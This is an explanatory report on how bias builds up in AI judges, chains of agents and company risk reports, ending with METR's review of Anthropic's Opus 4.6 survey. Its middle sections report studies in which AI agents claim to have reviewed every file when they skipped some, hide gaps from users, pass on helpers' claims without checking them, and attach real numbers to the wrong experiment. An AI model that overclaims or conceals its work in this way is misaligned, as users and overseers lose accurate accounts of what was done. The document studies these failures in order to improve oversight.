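An earlier verdict can influence a judge even if nobody presents it as expert opinion. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on 222 marketing messages that an older AI classifier had mislabelled. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the labels when it didn't see them, but only 11.3% when the old label appeared among the background details. In terms of the first section's formula, showing the reviewer the earlier answer roughly halved its correction share. On other messages, which GPT-4.1 had judged correctly by itself, adding a wrong label changed 10% of its verdicts to that label. The background details also marked the case as a repeat attempt, so the label may not account for the whole effect.

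A warning to disregard these details removed the average loss of accuracy on the marketing messages. But when GPT-4.1 scored a summary from 0 to 5, an earlier low score lowered the new one as much as it did without the warning. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving out earlier scores that the judge doesn't need.

A reviewer's silence can have the same effect as an approval. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked four AI judges whether answers cited internet standards that newer ones had replaced. The judges saw the title, date and summary of both documents. In some conditions they also saw an entry from a record of replacements, from which the researchers had deleted half of the links. These are the results for the 24 outdated citations whose link was missing:

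| Judge | Caught from the documents alone | Caught with the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The judges caught fewer even when the entry read only "no replacement recorded", which was true. When warned that the record was incomplete, every judge except Gemma recovered most of the lost catches, but false alarms also returned. The sample is small, though the drop recurred when Shah and colleagues deleted a different random half of the links.

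The manager in the first section made the same mistake by cutting the discount too far because somebody had checked the report. Here the record listed some of the errors, and the judges stopped finding the others, most of which they could have found without the record.

### Long accounts of the work and the threshold for approval

An AI agent's report often describes how carefully the agent checked its work. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that such descriptions made judges stricter. Five models judged restaurant recommendations that each had to meet several requirements, such as a low price and good service. Half of the recommendations broke one requirement, and the judge could always see a customer review that revealed the violation.

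The researchers varied only the assistant's account of its work. In the most elaborate version, the assistant claimed to have double-checked the requirement that the wrong recommendations broke.

| Account of the work | Wrong recommendations rejected | Correct recommendations rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 80% |
| Four-step summary | 99% | 50% | 75% |
| Check of each requirement | 100% | 60% | 70% |
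| The same, plus the double-checking claim | 100% | 60% | 70% |

In signal detection terms, the judges' threshold for approval rose while their ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones stayed about the same. That ability is hard to measure precisely here because the judges caught nearly every error. The effect varied widely between models. For Qwen3-Next-80B, false rejections rose from 58% with no account to 96% with the most elaborate one, but for Claude Opus 4.6 they rose only from 22% to 30%.

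The judges made false rejections partly because the customer reviews didn't name the restaurants they described. About 60% of the reasons the judges gave for false rejections were that they couldn't match a review to a restaurant. Adding the names eliminated that reason and reduced Qwen's false rejections under the most elaborate account from 96% to 65%. Even with the names, false rejections rose with the length of the account, from 25% when there was no account. The judges seem to have treated each claimed check as something they had to confirm, and some rejected the recommendation if no review confirmed the check.

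There were almost no errors left to catch in this experiment, so a stricter judge, which might otherwise offset a flattering reporter, mainly rejected more good work. Chen and colleagues estimate that the extra strictness would be worthwhile only if a missed error were about fifteen times as bad as a false rejection. They didn't test errors that the visible evidence doesn't reveal, and a convincing account might still mislead the judge about those.

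These judges resisted an assistant's praise for its own work, while the judges in Brown and colleagues' study often accepted praise from an outside expert. The models and tasks also differed, so the source of the praise may not explain the different results.

### A second model that diagnoses bias

Another remedy is to add a model that reviews the judge. In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained a bias detector that reads the case and the judge's verdict, decides whether the verdict looks biased, and explains why. If it finds bias, the judge reconsiders after reading the explanation. This repeats until the detector finds no bias or the process reaches a limit.

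To train it, the researchers collected cases that judges had decided correctly until an irrelevant detail changed, such as the length or order of the answers. In one version, they added a false claim that 90% of people preferred the worse answer. A stronger model wrote explanations of the judges' verdicts, and the researchers kept the explanations that correctly identified whether bias was present.

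Across eight judges, the detector raised accuracy by an average of 37 percentage points when the correct answer was much shorter than the wrong one, and by 10 points when judges were shown a false majority opinion. The published figures suggest that only about 4 of those 10 points came from restoring answers the judge had got right before seeing the majority opinion. The rest came from cases the judge had got wrong by itself. The test included only majorities that favoured the worse answer, so a detector that pushed judges away from any majority would have scored well. The test also couldn't show how often the detector would keep judges from correcting a mistake when the majority was right.

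In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared this detector with a simpler method in which the judge critiques its own verdict and then decides again. They used three newer judges and added three kinds of bias that the detector had not been trained on: fake citations, confident wording and professional formatting. On these biases, judges were less accurate with the detector than with no remedy in 5 of 9 cases, whereas self-critique improved accuracy in all 9. A detector trained on the new biases would probably do better, but someone would have to identify them first.

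Fake citations, the bias most like a planted expert verdict, remained the hardest to correct. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the wrong answer in 106 of 500 cases, and self-critique corrected only 28 of these. The model often recognised that a citation was fake but still concluded that its own verdict was unbiased. Warning the model about the bias before it judged corrected 62 of the 106. Here too, the citations always supported the wrong answer, so a judge could score better by distrusting all of them.

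### Correcting the pass rate

A company that mainly wants to know how much of its agents' work is sound can leave the judge as it is and correct the total. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, do this with a formula from medical testing. In this formula, sensitivity is the share of sound work that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of faulty work that it fails. The judge passes some sound work and some faulty work, so

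observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true pass rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Calibration estimates a judge's sensitivity and specificity by comparing its verdicts with human labels on a sample of the work. If the judge passes 60% of the work, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, the corrected estimate of the pass rate is (0.6 + 0.9 − 1)/(0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.5/0.7, or about 71%. The correction doesn't show which of the passes are wrong.

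The formula still works if the share of sound work changes after calibration, but not if the judge's error rates change. Suppose an upstream reviewer starts attaching approving notes, and the judge's specificity falls to 0.8. If the judge still passes 60% of the work, the correct estimate of the sound share is 0.4/0.6, or 67%. A company that keeps the old calibration will still report 71%.

Concealment can cause a much larger error. In the first section's example, review cut the share of slanted claims that the judge caught from 52% to 20%. Suppose there are also 900 sound claims, and the judge passes 90% of them. After review, 42 of the 942 remaining claims are slanted, or 4.5%. A company that calibrated the judge on unreviewed reports would estimate that share at 1.1%.

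Even with up-to-date figures, the correction is unreliable if the judge is weak. The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is close to zero for a weak judge, so a small error in the observed rate becomes a large error in the corrected rate. A 1-point error becomes 1.4 points with the original values and 10 points in the concealment example.

The judge's error rates can also depend on which model's answers it is judging. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI judges mark two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.53 on one model's answers and 0.18 on the other's. On these questions, using one calibration for both models could make the better model look clearly worse. In Fiedler's simulations, a large enough mismatch made the corrected comparison less accurate than the raw one.

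Replacing the judge also makes an old calibration unreliable. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends first testing the new model on a fixed set of labelled examples. If all its scores have moved up or down together, recalibration is enough. If it ranks the examples differently, the company has to score the old work again. If it can't distinguish good work from bad, the company shouldn't use it.

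If the judge's errors depend on something observable, such as answer length, Lee and colleagues suggest calibrating separately for each group and averaging the results. A company could do the same for reports that arrive with an approving note, a critical note or no note. Each group would need its own labelled sample, though. In one of their examples, it takes about 200 labels to narrow the estimate to a range of 10 points.

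## Teams of AI agents that pass reports along

The AI judges in the last section often changed their verdicts after reading just one earlier verdict. In a team of agents, most agents read what others have written before they answer, so these influences could add up. Many coding tools let a lead agent divide a job among subagents and combine their reports into one for the user. In that setup, the subagents are the reporters, the lead agent is the reviewer and the user is the judge.

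### How opinions grow along a chain

*Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2026) adapts 70 scenarios from a discrimination test by Anthropic. Each scenario describes three people, such as applicants for a work visa, who are in nearly the same situation but differ in age, gender and race. An agent gives the probability that it would choose each person, along with a reason. The next agent reads the scenario and the earlier reasons, then answers in the same way.

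Li and colleagues treat equal probabilities as unbiased and any departure from them as bias. They measure the departure with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. It is 0 when all shares are equal and rises as they become more unequal. With three options, it works out to

Gini = ⅔ × (largest probability − smallest probability)

An agent that answers 60%, 20% and 20% scores 0.267. If the next agent answers 70%, 20% and 10%, it scores 0.4. The highest possible score is 0.667, for an agent that is certain of one person. (A formula in the paper's main text uses a different scale, but its worked examples and tables fit this one.)

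In the simplest test, four copies of the same model answered one after another. These are the average scores:

| Model | First agent | Second agent | Fourth agent | Change from first to fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.270 | 0.353 | 0.384 | +42% |
| GLM-4v-flash | 0.151 | 0.163 | 0.194 | +29% |
| Gemini-1.5-pro | 0.149 | 0.122 | 0.119 | −20% |
| Qwen-Max | 0.140 | 0.176 | 0.212 | +52% |
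| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.133 | 0.168 | 0.186 | +39% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.099 | 0.143 | 0.163 | +65% |
| GPT-4o | 0.077 | 0.097 | 0.109 | +41% |
| Step-1-flash | 0.070 | 0.071 | 0.085 | +22% |

Scores rose in seven of the eight chains. For GPT-4o, the average difference between the most and least favoured person grew from about 12 percentage points to 16. Gemini-1.5-pro's scores fell, although Li and colleagues describe the growth as consistent. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

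Since the four agents are identical, the first one's answer is roughly what the others would have given alone, so the growth probably comes from reading earlier reasons. Agents may be counting one opinion twice. Suppose an agent that would answer 40%, 30% and 30% alone reads the same answer from a copy of itself and treats it as independent evidence. Multiplying the two sets of probabilities and rescaling them gives 47%, 26.5% and 26.5%, which doubles the Gini score from 0.07 to 0.14, even though the copy added no information. The second agents in the experiment raised the score by at most 45%, so any double counting was only partial. The growth was also stronger when agents read everyone's reasons than when they read only the previous agent's.

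Giving the agents different jobs didn't stop the bias from growing. In one version, a Judger answered first, an Analyst examined the case, a Reflector assessed the earlier analyses, and a Summarizer gave the final answer. The Reflector, which comes closest to a reviewer, scored lower than the Analyst in six of eight chains. With DeepSeek-V3, the score fell from 0.147 to 0.091, below the Judger's 0.116. But the Summarizer scored higher than the Reflector in all eight chains, and DeepSeek-V3's score rose back to 0.148. The Summarizer may have gone back to the analyses that the Reflector had toned down. If so, a reviewer's correction is more likely to last if no other agent rewrites the answer afterwards.

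Li and colleagues also tried three networks in which some agents work side by side. In a "spindle", two agents read the Judger's reasons, a Summarizer combines their answers, and the pattern repeats. In a parallel network, separate lines meet at the end, and in a fully connected one, agents exchange more of their reasons along the way. For every model in every network, the last agent scored higher than the first, by 2% to 133%. The smallest increase, 2%, came from DeepSeek-R1 in the parallel network, where the agent in the role of a lawyer scored only 0.16 while the doctor, engineer and merchant all scored above 0.35. The lawyer's low score seems to have held the Summarizer's score down.

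Linking four fully connected teams end to end raised the scores further, but more than half of the increase came in the first team. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.067 at the start to 0.133 after one team and 0.160 after four. This is similar to the levelling off in the first section, where each layer adds some slant and removes some.

Mixing models slowed the growth but didn't stop it. After four rounds, a team of GPT-4o-mini agents scored 2.04 times as high as its first agent, a team of DeepSeek-R1 agents 1.20 times, and a team that combined the two 1.44 times. Li and colleagues tried only this one pair. There is some reason to expect mixing to help, because Bosnjakovic (2026), in *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, found that models from the same developer share some tendencies, such as how readily they defer to authority. Bosnjakovic argues that a system built on one developer's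 models could compound these tendencies, but didn't test any chains of agents. Bosnjakovic also cites Li and colleagues' result as a reason not to treat mixing as an established remedy.

### Does the growth have a direction?

A higher Gini score means that the answers are more lopsided, but the score doesn't measure which group they favour. If a chain increasingly favours the youngest person in half of the scenarios and the oldest in the other half, its score rises even though neither group gains on average. Rising scores alone therefore can't establish that a bias is compounding, because compounding requires consistent growth in one direction.

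Some of the lopsided answers may not be biased. In one scenario, agents had to choose who should get a kidney, and gave a 50-year-old an 80 to 90% chance of being chosen over patients aged 80 and 90, because the younger patient would probably benefit for longer. In another, agents had to decide whether to suspend the accounts of three users who had posted something close to hate speech. Agents in a chain raised a 100-year-old woman's probability of being "prioritised" from 50% to 70%, but it isn't clear whether being prioritised would help her or get her suspended.

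Li and colleagues report the direction of the bias for one chain, which used DeepSeek-V3. Its last agent tended to choose younger people, women and Black people. This result covers only that agent's choices, so it doesn't show whether the preference grew along the chain.

The experiment also doesn't show what happens when a reviewer tries to remove bias. The prompts told agents to consider age, race and gender, and none of the eight role descriptions told an agent to correct a bias in earlier answers. In the earlier formula's terms, the experiment mainly measures the slant that readers add (a), with little deliberate correction (c).

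In another test, Li and colleagues added a sentence to the visa scenario about how often young people produce innovations. Without it, a Gemini model had given the youngest applicant, aged 40, a probability of 40%. With it, the first agent gave him 60% and the next three each gave him 70%. Most of the increase therefore came from the first agent, before any agent had passed on a report, although Li and colleagues present the result as a chain amplifying a bias.

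*Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun, 2026) provides better evidence of direction. In its experiment, 50 copies of the small model Llama 3.2 discussed a policy for ten rounds. Opinions ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), and every agent read all the others' opinions and reasons. Most agents started between −1 and +1 and could move one step per round. In some runs, a few agents stayed at +2 throughout. The table shows the other agents' average movement, with a plus sign for movement towards agreement.

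| Topic | No fixed agents | 4 fixed agents | 10 fixed agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety regulation | +0.02 | +0.68 | +1.49 |
| Vaccine mandates | +0.66 | +1.55 | +1.89 |
| Stricter immigration policy | +0.78 | +1.51 | +1.91 |
| Aggressive climate action | +0.77 | +1.05 | +1.92 |

When a fifth of the agents held fixed opinions, nearly all the others came to agree with them. Even without any fixed agents, opinions on three of the four topics drifted the same way, so a discussion among copies of a model can develop a bias that nobody introduced. The agents moved towards both stricter immigration rules and stronger climate action, which suggests a habit of agreeing with whatever is proposed more than a political preference. But these agents were exchanging opinions on policy and had no facts to check, whereas reports about work that an agent has or hasn't done can be checked against more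 evidence.

### Agents that claim to have read everything

Coding agents mostly overstate their success when they report on their own work, as the first section described. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, using jobs where an agent could have done everything the user asked. They gave twelve models five review jobs of 100 to 519 files each, including deciding whether a payments service was ready for release and vetting 240 mathematical proofs. The files for each job fitted within the amount of text each model could handle at once.

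The researchers asked the agents to explain the scope of their review, then compared the explanation with a record of what the agents had opened. They gave an agent credit for a file if it had seen even one line found only in that file. Even by this generous standard, agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%). An AI judge then sorted the reports from those runs by what they told the user. The table shows seven of the models.

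| Model | Runs that missed a file | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 17% | 19% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 4% | 40% | 56% |
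| All twelve models | 774 of 1,140 | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it falsely claims a full review or doesn't disclose that the review was incomplete. By that definition, 80% of the reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. Grok-4.6 seldom made a false claim, but it usually didn't tell users about the missing files.

These reports can hide problems. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed more (77%), but their users had a warning.

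The rates may be lower in everyday use. Smyth and colleagues designed the jobs to require tedious reading, because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The test also has no category for an agent that opens every file and then reports a gap, so it can't measure how often agents understate their work.

### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

An agent can also misreport work it actually did. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied papers in which AI agents described their own experiments. Nine agents each worked on 15 open research problems, and an AI judge passed only 21 of the 135 papers on research integrity.

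Annotators checked 211 reported results from a sample of the papers against the agents' files and found proper support for 158. The other 53 included 47 real numbers that belonged to something else and 6 with no source in the files. After adjustment for how the researchers chose the sample, misattributed numbers made up about 81% of the unsupported results.

In one paper, the agent reported a score of 0.9992 for its new method, but the score came from the older method that the new one was meant to beat. Another agent presented the result of a single run as the average of three. A third reported that its method multiplied the number of operations by 1.57, but that figure appeared in its files only as a time in seconds.

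Searching the files for a reported number misses most of these mistakes, because the number usually does appear there. Such a search accepted 87 to 95% of the unsupported numbers, so a manager who asks whether a figure "is in the logs" would usually get a truthful yes even when the figure is unsupported.

The annotators recorded where each number came from, but not whether the mistakes made the paper look better. Some mistakes could be random, such as the time that became a multiplier. Others probably make the results look better. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a case study by Owen in which agents ran many near-identical training runs, submitted the best results, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. Until someone counts how many misattributed numbers favor the paper, the misattributions are evidence of unreliable reports but only weak evidence of directional bias.

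### What happens when a lead agent uses helpers

Smyth and colleagues also tested delegation in 1,200 more runs of the same five jobs, using three Claude models and three GPT models. The lead agent had to give substantial parts of the work to helpers in half of the runs and do everything itself in the other half. The researchers counted a file as opened if either the lead or a helper had seen part of it. The counts below are calculated from their published rates.

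| | No helpers | Helpers required |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that missed at least one file | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Admitted the gap | 66 | 12 |
| Didn't mention it | 69 | 85 |
| Claimed a full review | 207 | 98 |
| Planted defects reported | 50% | 70% |

Helpers made the reviews more thorough and reduced the number of misleading reports from 276 to 183. But when there was a gap, the user's chance of learning about it fell from 19% to 6%, which is an instance of concealment.

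A user who trusts every report that doesn't admit a gap would still do better with helpers, because 31% of those reports hid a gap with helpers, compared with 52% without. The danger is greater for a user who has learned to rely on agents' admissions to decide where to look.

The fall in admissions came mainly from the Claude models, because the GPT models hardly ever admitted a gap in either condition. Part of the fall may reflect which reviews remained incomplete. If helpers mostly fixed the reviews whose gaps an agent would have admitted, the share of misleading reports among the reviews still incomplete would rise even if no agent became less honest.

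The experiment doesn't show how the false claims arose. A helper may have told the lead that it had read everything when it hadn't. Or the helper may have reported a gap and the lead left that out. Or the lead may have failed to assign some files and then assumed the helpers had covered them. Each would need a different remedy.

Anthropic acknowledges that the first of these can happen. Smyth and colleagues quote its system card for Claude Opus 5, a document about the model's abilities and risks, where Anthropic writes that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". This shows that the behaviour occurs, but not how often it occurs or how many of the relayed claims are false.

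Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 also describes a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. A helper that does this gives its lead no warning to pass on, so even a lead that repeats every warning it receives would send the user an overconfident report.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the new model is less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it has completed a task. But the model is also less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and it more often follows instructions to state something it knows to be false if it judges the harm to be low. These findings don't show whether the model checks what its helpers tell it.

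According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found when GPT-5.6 models worked on code. The company had earlier tried to reduce false claims by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models were released after that change, but 94% of their reports on incomplete reviews in the main experiment were misleading. Training a model to admit that it can't do a task may not teach it to admit that it skipped part of a task it could have done.

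### What a summary leaves out

A lead agent can mislead the user without stating anything false. Suppose ten helpers each test part of the checkout page, and three of their reports include a warning, such as "the refund tests didn't run because the test server was down". The lead has to fit all ten reports into a paragraph. It will probably keep the ten main results, because the user asked for them, but each warning may have only a 50% chance of being included. The user would then see none of the warnings 12.5% of the time (0.5³). If another agent shortens the report again in the same way, each warning's chance of reaching the user falls to 25%, and the user sees none of them 42% of the time (0.75³).

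The report would lean towards success even if every remaining sentence were true, because the summaries drop warnings more readily than results. In the formula, this is the slant a, which the reviewer adds in the reporter's favour. The 50% figure is only an illustration. None of these studies measured how often lead agents drop their helpers' warnings.

Combining reports can also turn several small overclaims into one large one. The combined claim "We tested the whole page" is false if any helper skipped part of it. If each of ten helpers independently leaves an unreported gap 5% of the time, the combined claim is false about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A helper with few files to read may leave fewer gaps than one agent with hundreds, which would explain why helpers improved coverage overall. The user still can't tell from the combined claim which part of the page to check.

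Summaries usually leave out records as well as doubts. A helper's session shows which files it opened and which tests it ran, but the user may receive only the line "all tests pass". Smyth and colleagues could identify false claims because they had collected the sessions of both the lead and its helpers. They could use the same records to find out how those claims arose, by finding the first report that contains each false claim and the last that contains each warning. This would also show whether overstatement grows from helper to lead, which so far has only been inferred from studies of opinion chains and of agents' own reports.

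In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about ways agents depart from what users expect, including by misrepresenting their actions. The failures participants considered most severe were also the ones they thought would be hardest to notice. These are opinions, not measured detection rates.

Checking an agent's reported numbers is hard even with its records. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 each reported number, the surrounding text and the three best-matching entries from the agent's files. It accepted 95% of the properly supported numbers, but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. The researchers' own program compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the files, and checks that slightly altered numbers match less well. It accepted only 7 of the 53 unsupported numbers, but it accepted only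 about half of the supported ones.

On papers and claims that the researchers hadn't used to tune any of the methods, 51 of the 52 numbers that both the program and the model accepted had proper support. The program didn't accept 126 numbers, but 80 of those were correctly reported, so numbers that fail its check need a closer look before anyone rejects them.

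## Outside review of an AI company's risk reports

Much like a lead agent, a company that reports on the risks of its own AI models gathers answers from its staff, condenses them into a few sentences, and passes those to people who can't see the originals. In February 2026, Anthropic published two such reports about Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do by themselves, reviewed one of the reports and a section of the other.

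Anthropic is therefore the reporter and METR is the reviewer. The judges are the officials, customers and members of the public who decide how much to trust the company. For each report, METR published one review of the text it first received and another that accounted for Anthropic's corrections, so outsiders can compare the two.

### From five yes answers to none

Anthropic's safety policy sets extra requirements for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 scored so well on most of the automated tests that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out this ability. Anthropic therefore based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, described in the model's system card. The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to its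 tools and scaffolding (the software around the model). Eleven people thought this was unlikely, three thought it was likely, and two thought it was already possible.

Several of the last five had given other answers that didn't fit, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and wrote that each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

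Later accounts of the result omitted the five yes answers. Anthropic gave the full split in the system card, but summarised the result as 0 of 16 a page earlier and again in its Sabotage Risk Report, which covers the risk of a model deliberately undermining the company's work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers several kinds of catastrophic risk, states that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." The passage refers readers to the system card and admits that the threshold has become harder to rule out, but it mentions neither the five people nor the follow-up. SmarterX (2026), an AI education company, told its readers that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

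METR corrected the claim in two steps. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) objected that "0 of 16" somewhat overstated the result, because five people had first answered yes. The review also said that all five had changed their answers to no after the follow-up, which turned out to be wrong. During METR's next review, Anthropic disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The company had counted this person as a no because they were "clearly answering something different".

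| Source | Account of the survey |
|---|---|
| First answers | 11 unlikely, 3 likely, 2 already possible |
| System card, details | The same split, then second thoughts from all five |
| System card, summary | 0 of 16 |
| Sabotage Risk Report | 0 of 16 |
| METR, March | Five said yes at first, and all five later said no |
| Risk Report | None |
| METR, May | 15 put the chance below 50% after follow-up, 1 never directly answered |

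METR's first correction repeated part of the error because METR relied on Anthropic's account of the follow-up. METR found the rest only after Anthropic shared the survey questions and details of what the five had said.

### Asking only the people who said yes

Re-asking people whose answers look odd is sensible, but re-asking only those on one side biases the count. Suppose three of the five yes answers and two of the eleven no answers were slips. Then two people in each group really mean yes, so the true count is four.

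| | Yes answers | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No follow-up | 5 | +1 |
| Follow-up with the five who said yes | 2 | −2 |
| Follow-up with all 16 | 4 | 0 |

More generally, if u of the yes answers and v of the no answers are slips, the first count is too high by u − v, and the count after one-sided follow-up is too low by v. Because the follow-up can remove yes answers but never add any, it lowers the count even if everyone is honest and nobody feels pressure.

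One-sided follow-up still improves the count if u is more than twice v. That may well be the case here, since Anthropic's account suggests that most of the five had misunderstood the threshold or hadn't thought it through. But estimating v requires following up with the people who said no, and METR describes the follow-up as limited to people whose answers implied more risk.

Some of the other eleven may have had a harder threshold in mind, just as some of the five had an easier one. Staff estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. If the person who reported 700% also thought the model couldn't replace an entry-level researcher, it might have been worth asking them about those two answers too. There were only eleven people, so Anthropic could have asked them all. A company with a larger survey could re-ask a random sample from both sides, much as the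 engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings.

METR also worried that staff might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form, but it rated this a minor issue. METR saw only Anthropic's summaries of the conversations, which gave it no reason to suspect strong pressure.

### What a count of zero can show

Counting the missing answer correctly changes the result only slightly, from 0 of 16 to 0 of 15. Most of METR's objections to the survey would apply even if the count were correct.

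The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 15 had put the chance at 40%, the number of yes answers would still have been zero, the same as if they had all put it at 1%. Anthropic used the survey as its main evidence that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but a 40% chance of crossing the threshold within three months would hardly support that. METR suggests adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people give any percentage.

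Sixteen people is also a small sample. If 18% of all staff believed the model could do the job, a random group of 15, the number who answered, would still give no yes answers about one time in twenty. The actual sample wasn't random, though Anthropic had deliberately included people who were not heavy users of the model.

METR also doubts that people can answer such questions accurately. Its own experiments with software developers found that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work. It is especially sceptical of guesses about what a model could do with better tools when staff have barely used the model.

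METR thinks the survey's wording could also plausibly have led staff to understate what the model can do, though it rated the problem as minor. The survey's title included the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule in or out, and the label above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

Most of these problems make the risk look lower, but that is weaker evidence of a biased reporter than it may seem. METR was looking for reasons to doubt a reassuring report, just as auditors look harder for overstated profits than for understated ones. Anthropic also told METR that flaws in one experiment had probably made Opus 4.6 look better at hidden sabotage than it is, which would make the risk look higher.

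Anthropic also had less to gain from reporting a count of zero than one might expect. For a model above the threshold, its policy required a certain level of security and a written case that the risks from misaligned goals were acceptable. The company already had that security in place, and it had decided to write the case anyway because it considered the result uncertain. It had not set a number of yes answers that would count as crossing the threshold, but it expected a model that powerful to get many, from staff in most areas of its work. An honest account of the five answers probably would not have changed the decision or the safeguards, so the omission looks more like careless summarizing than an attempt to avoid a rule.

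### Two reviews of each report

METR received the Sabotage Risk Report on 11 February and sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic revised the report, and METR wrote a second review of the version it received on 3 March. METR published both reviews.

In May, METR did the same for the part of the Risk Report about automated research. This time it wrote its updated review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), before seeing a revised text, and based it on the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

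METR calls an issue significant if it creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim, and minor if it is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. These are the numbers of issues in METR's lists:

| | Significant | Minor |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage Risk Report, as received | 8 | 15 |
| Sabotage Risk Report, revised | 6 | 9 |
| Automated research section, as received | 5 | 4 |
| Automated research section, with expected changes | 4 | 3 |

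The fall in these numbers isn't a correction share, because some issues matter far more than others and METR decides how to divide them. But the removed issues show what a revision can easily fix. In May, Anthropic planned to make clear that one person had never directly answered. It also planned to add the word "modest", which the Risk Report had left out, although the survey question was about "modest" improvements to scaffolding. The omission could matter because, according to the system card, some staff thought Opus 4.6 could already do the job with powerful enough scaffolding.

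Both changes take a few words. Anthropic would have had to rerun the survey to fix its answer options or its sample, and those objections stayed in the updated review. In March, several of the removed issues were also requests to explain the reasoning or state a claim more clearly. The objection to "0 of 16" stayed because Anthropic had kept that sentence in the revised report.

The expected changes affected METR's summary much more than they affected the evidence. In the summary of its original May review, METR (2026) reported a significant issue with how Anthropic presented its evidence, because the company had counted a missing response as a negative one. In the updated summary, METR reported no issues with the presentation. METR explains in a footnote that this assumes a correction, and it describes the removed issues in an appendix. But someone who reads only the updated summary could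 easily conclude that Anthropic had presented the evidence well from the start.

METR recommends, as it did in March, that readers use the original review, because it covers the report as METR first received it. An original review shows how accurate the company's reporting is before outsiders correct it, which readers need to know when judging anything METR didn't check. That includes the Risk Report's sections on chemical and biological weapons and any later report Anthropic publishes without outside review. Judging the company by the revised text would be the mistake Azevedo calls masking, in which a reviewer's corrections make the reporter look more reliable than it is.

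Still, the number of issues in one section is a poor guide to the rest of the report. METR found nine issues in a section of about five pages, but seven concerned the same survey, and other sections may rest on better evidence.

The revised review lists the objections that remain, which helps readers decide whether to believe the corrected text. Publishing it alongside the original gives the company credit for its corrections without hiding how much help it needed.

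Readers of an earlier report, Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), had less to compare because reviewers had improved the text before it was published. Anthropic finished the main draft in August 2025, sent it to METR and an internal team, and edited it in response to their reviews.

### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. But it concluded that the Risk Report didn't contain enough evidence to show this, and that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied on the report alone.

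METR based its agreement largely on evidence outside the report. It had run its own tests of Opus 4.6's abilities. The model had also been available to the public for months, and METR knew of no credible reports that it had largely automated any field of research that could be dangerous. Anthropic had privately given METR examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it, which METR found helpful but not sufficient.

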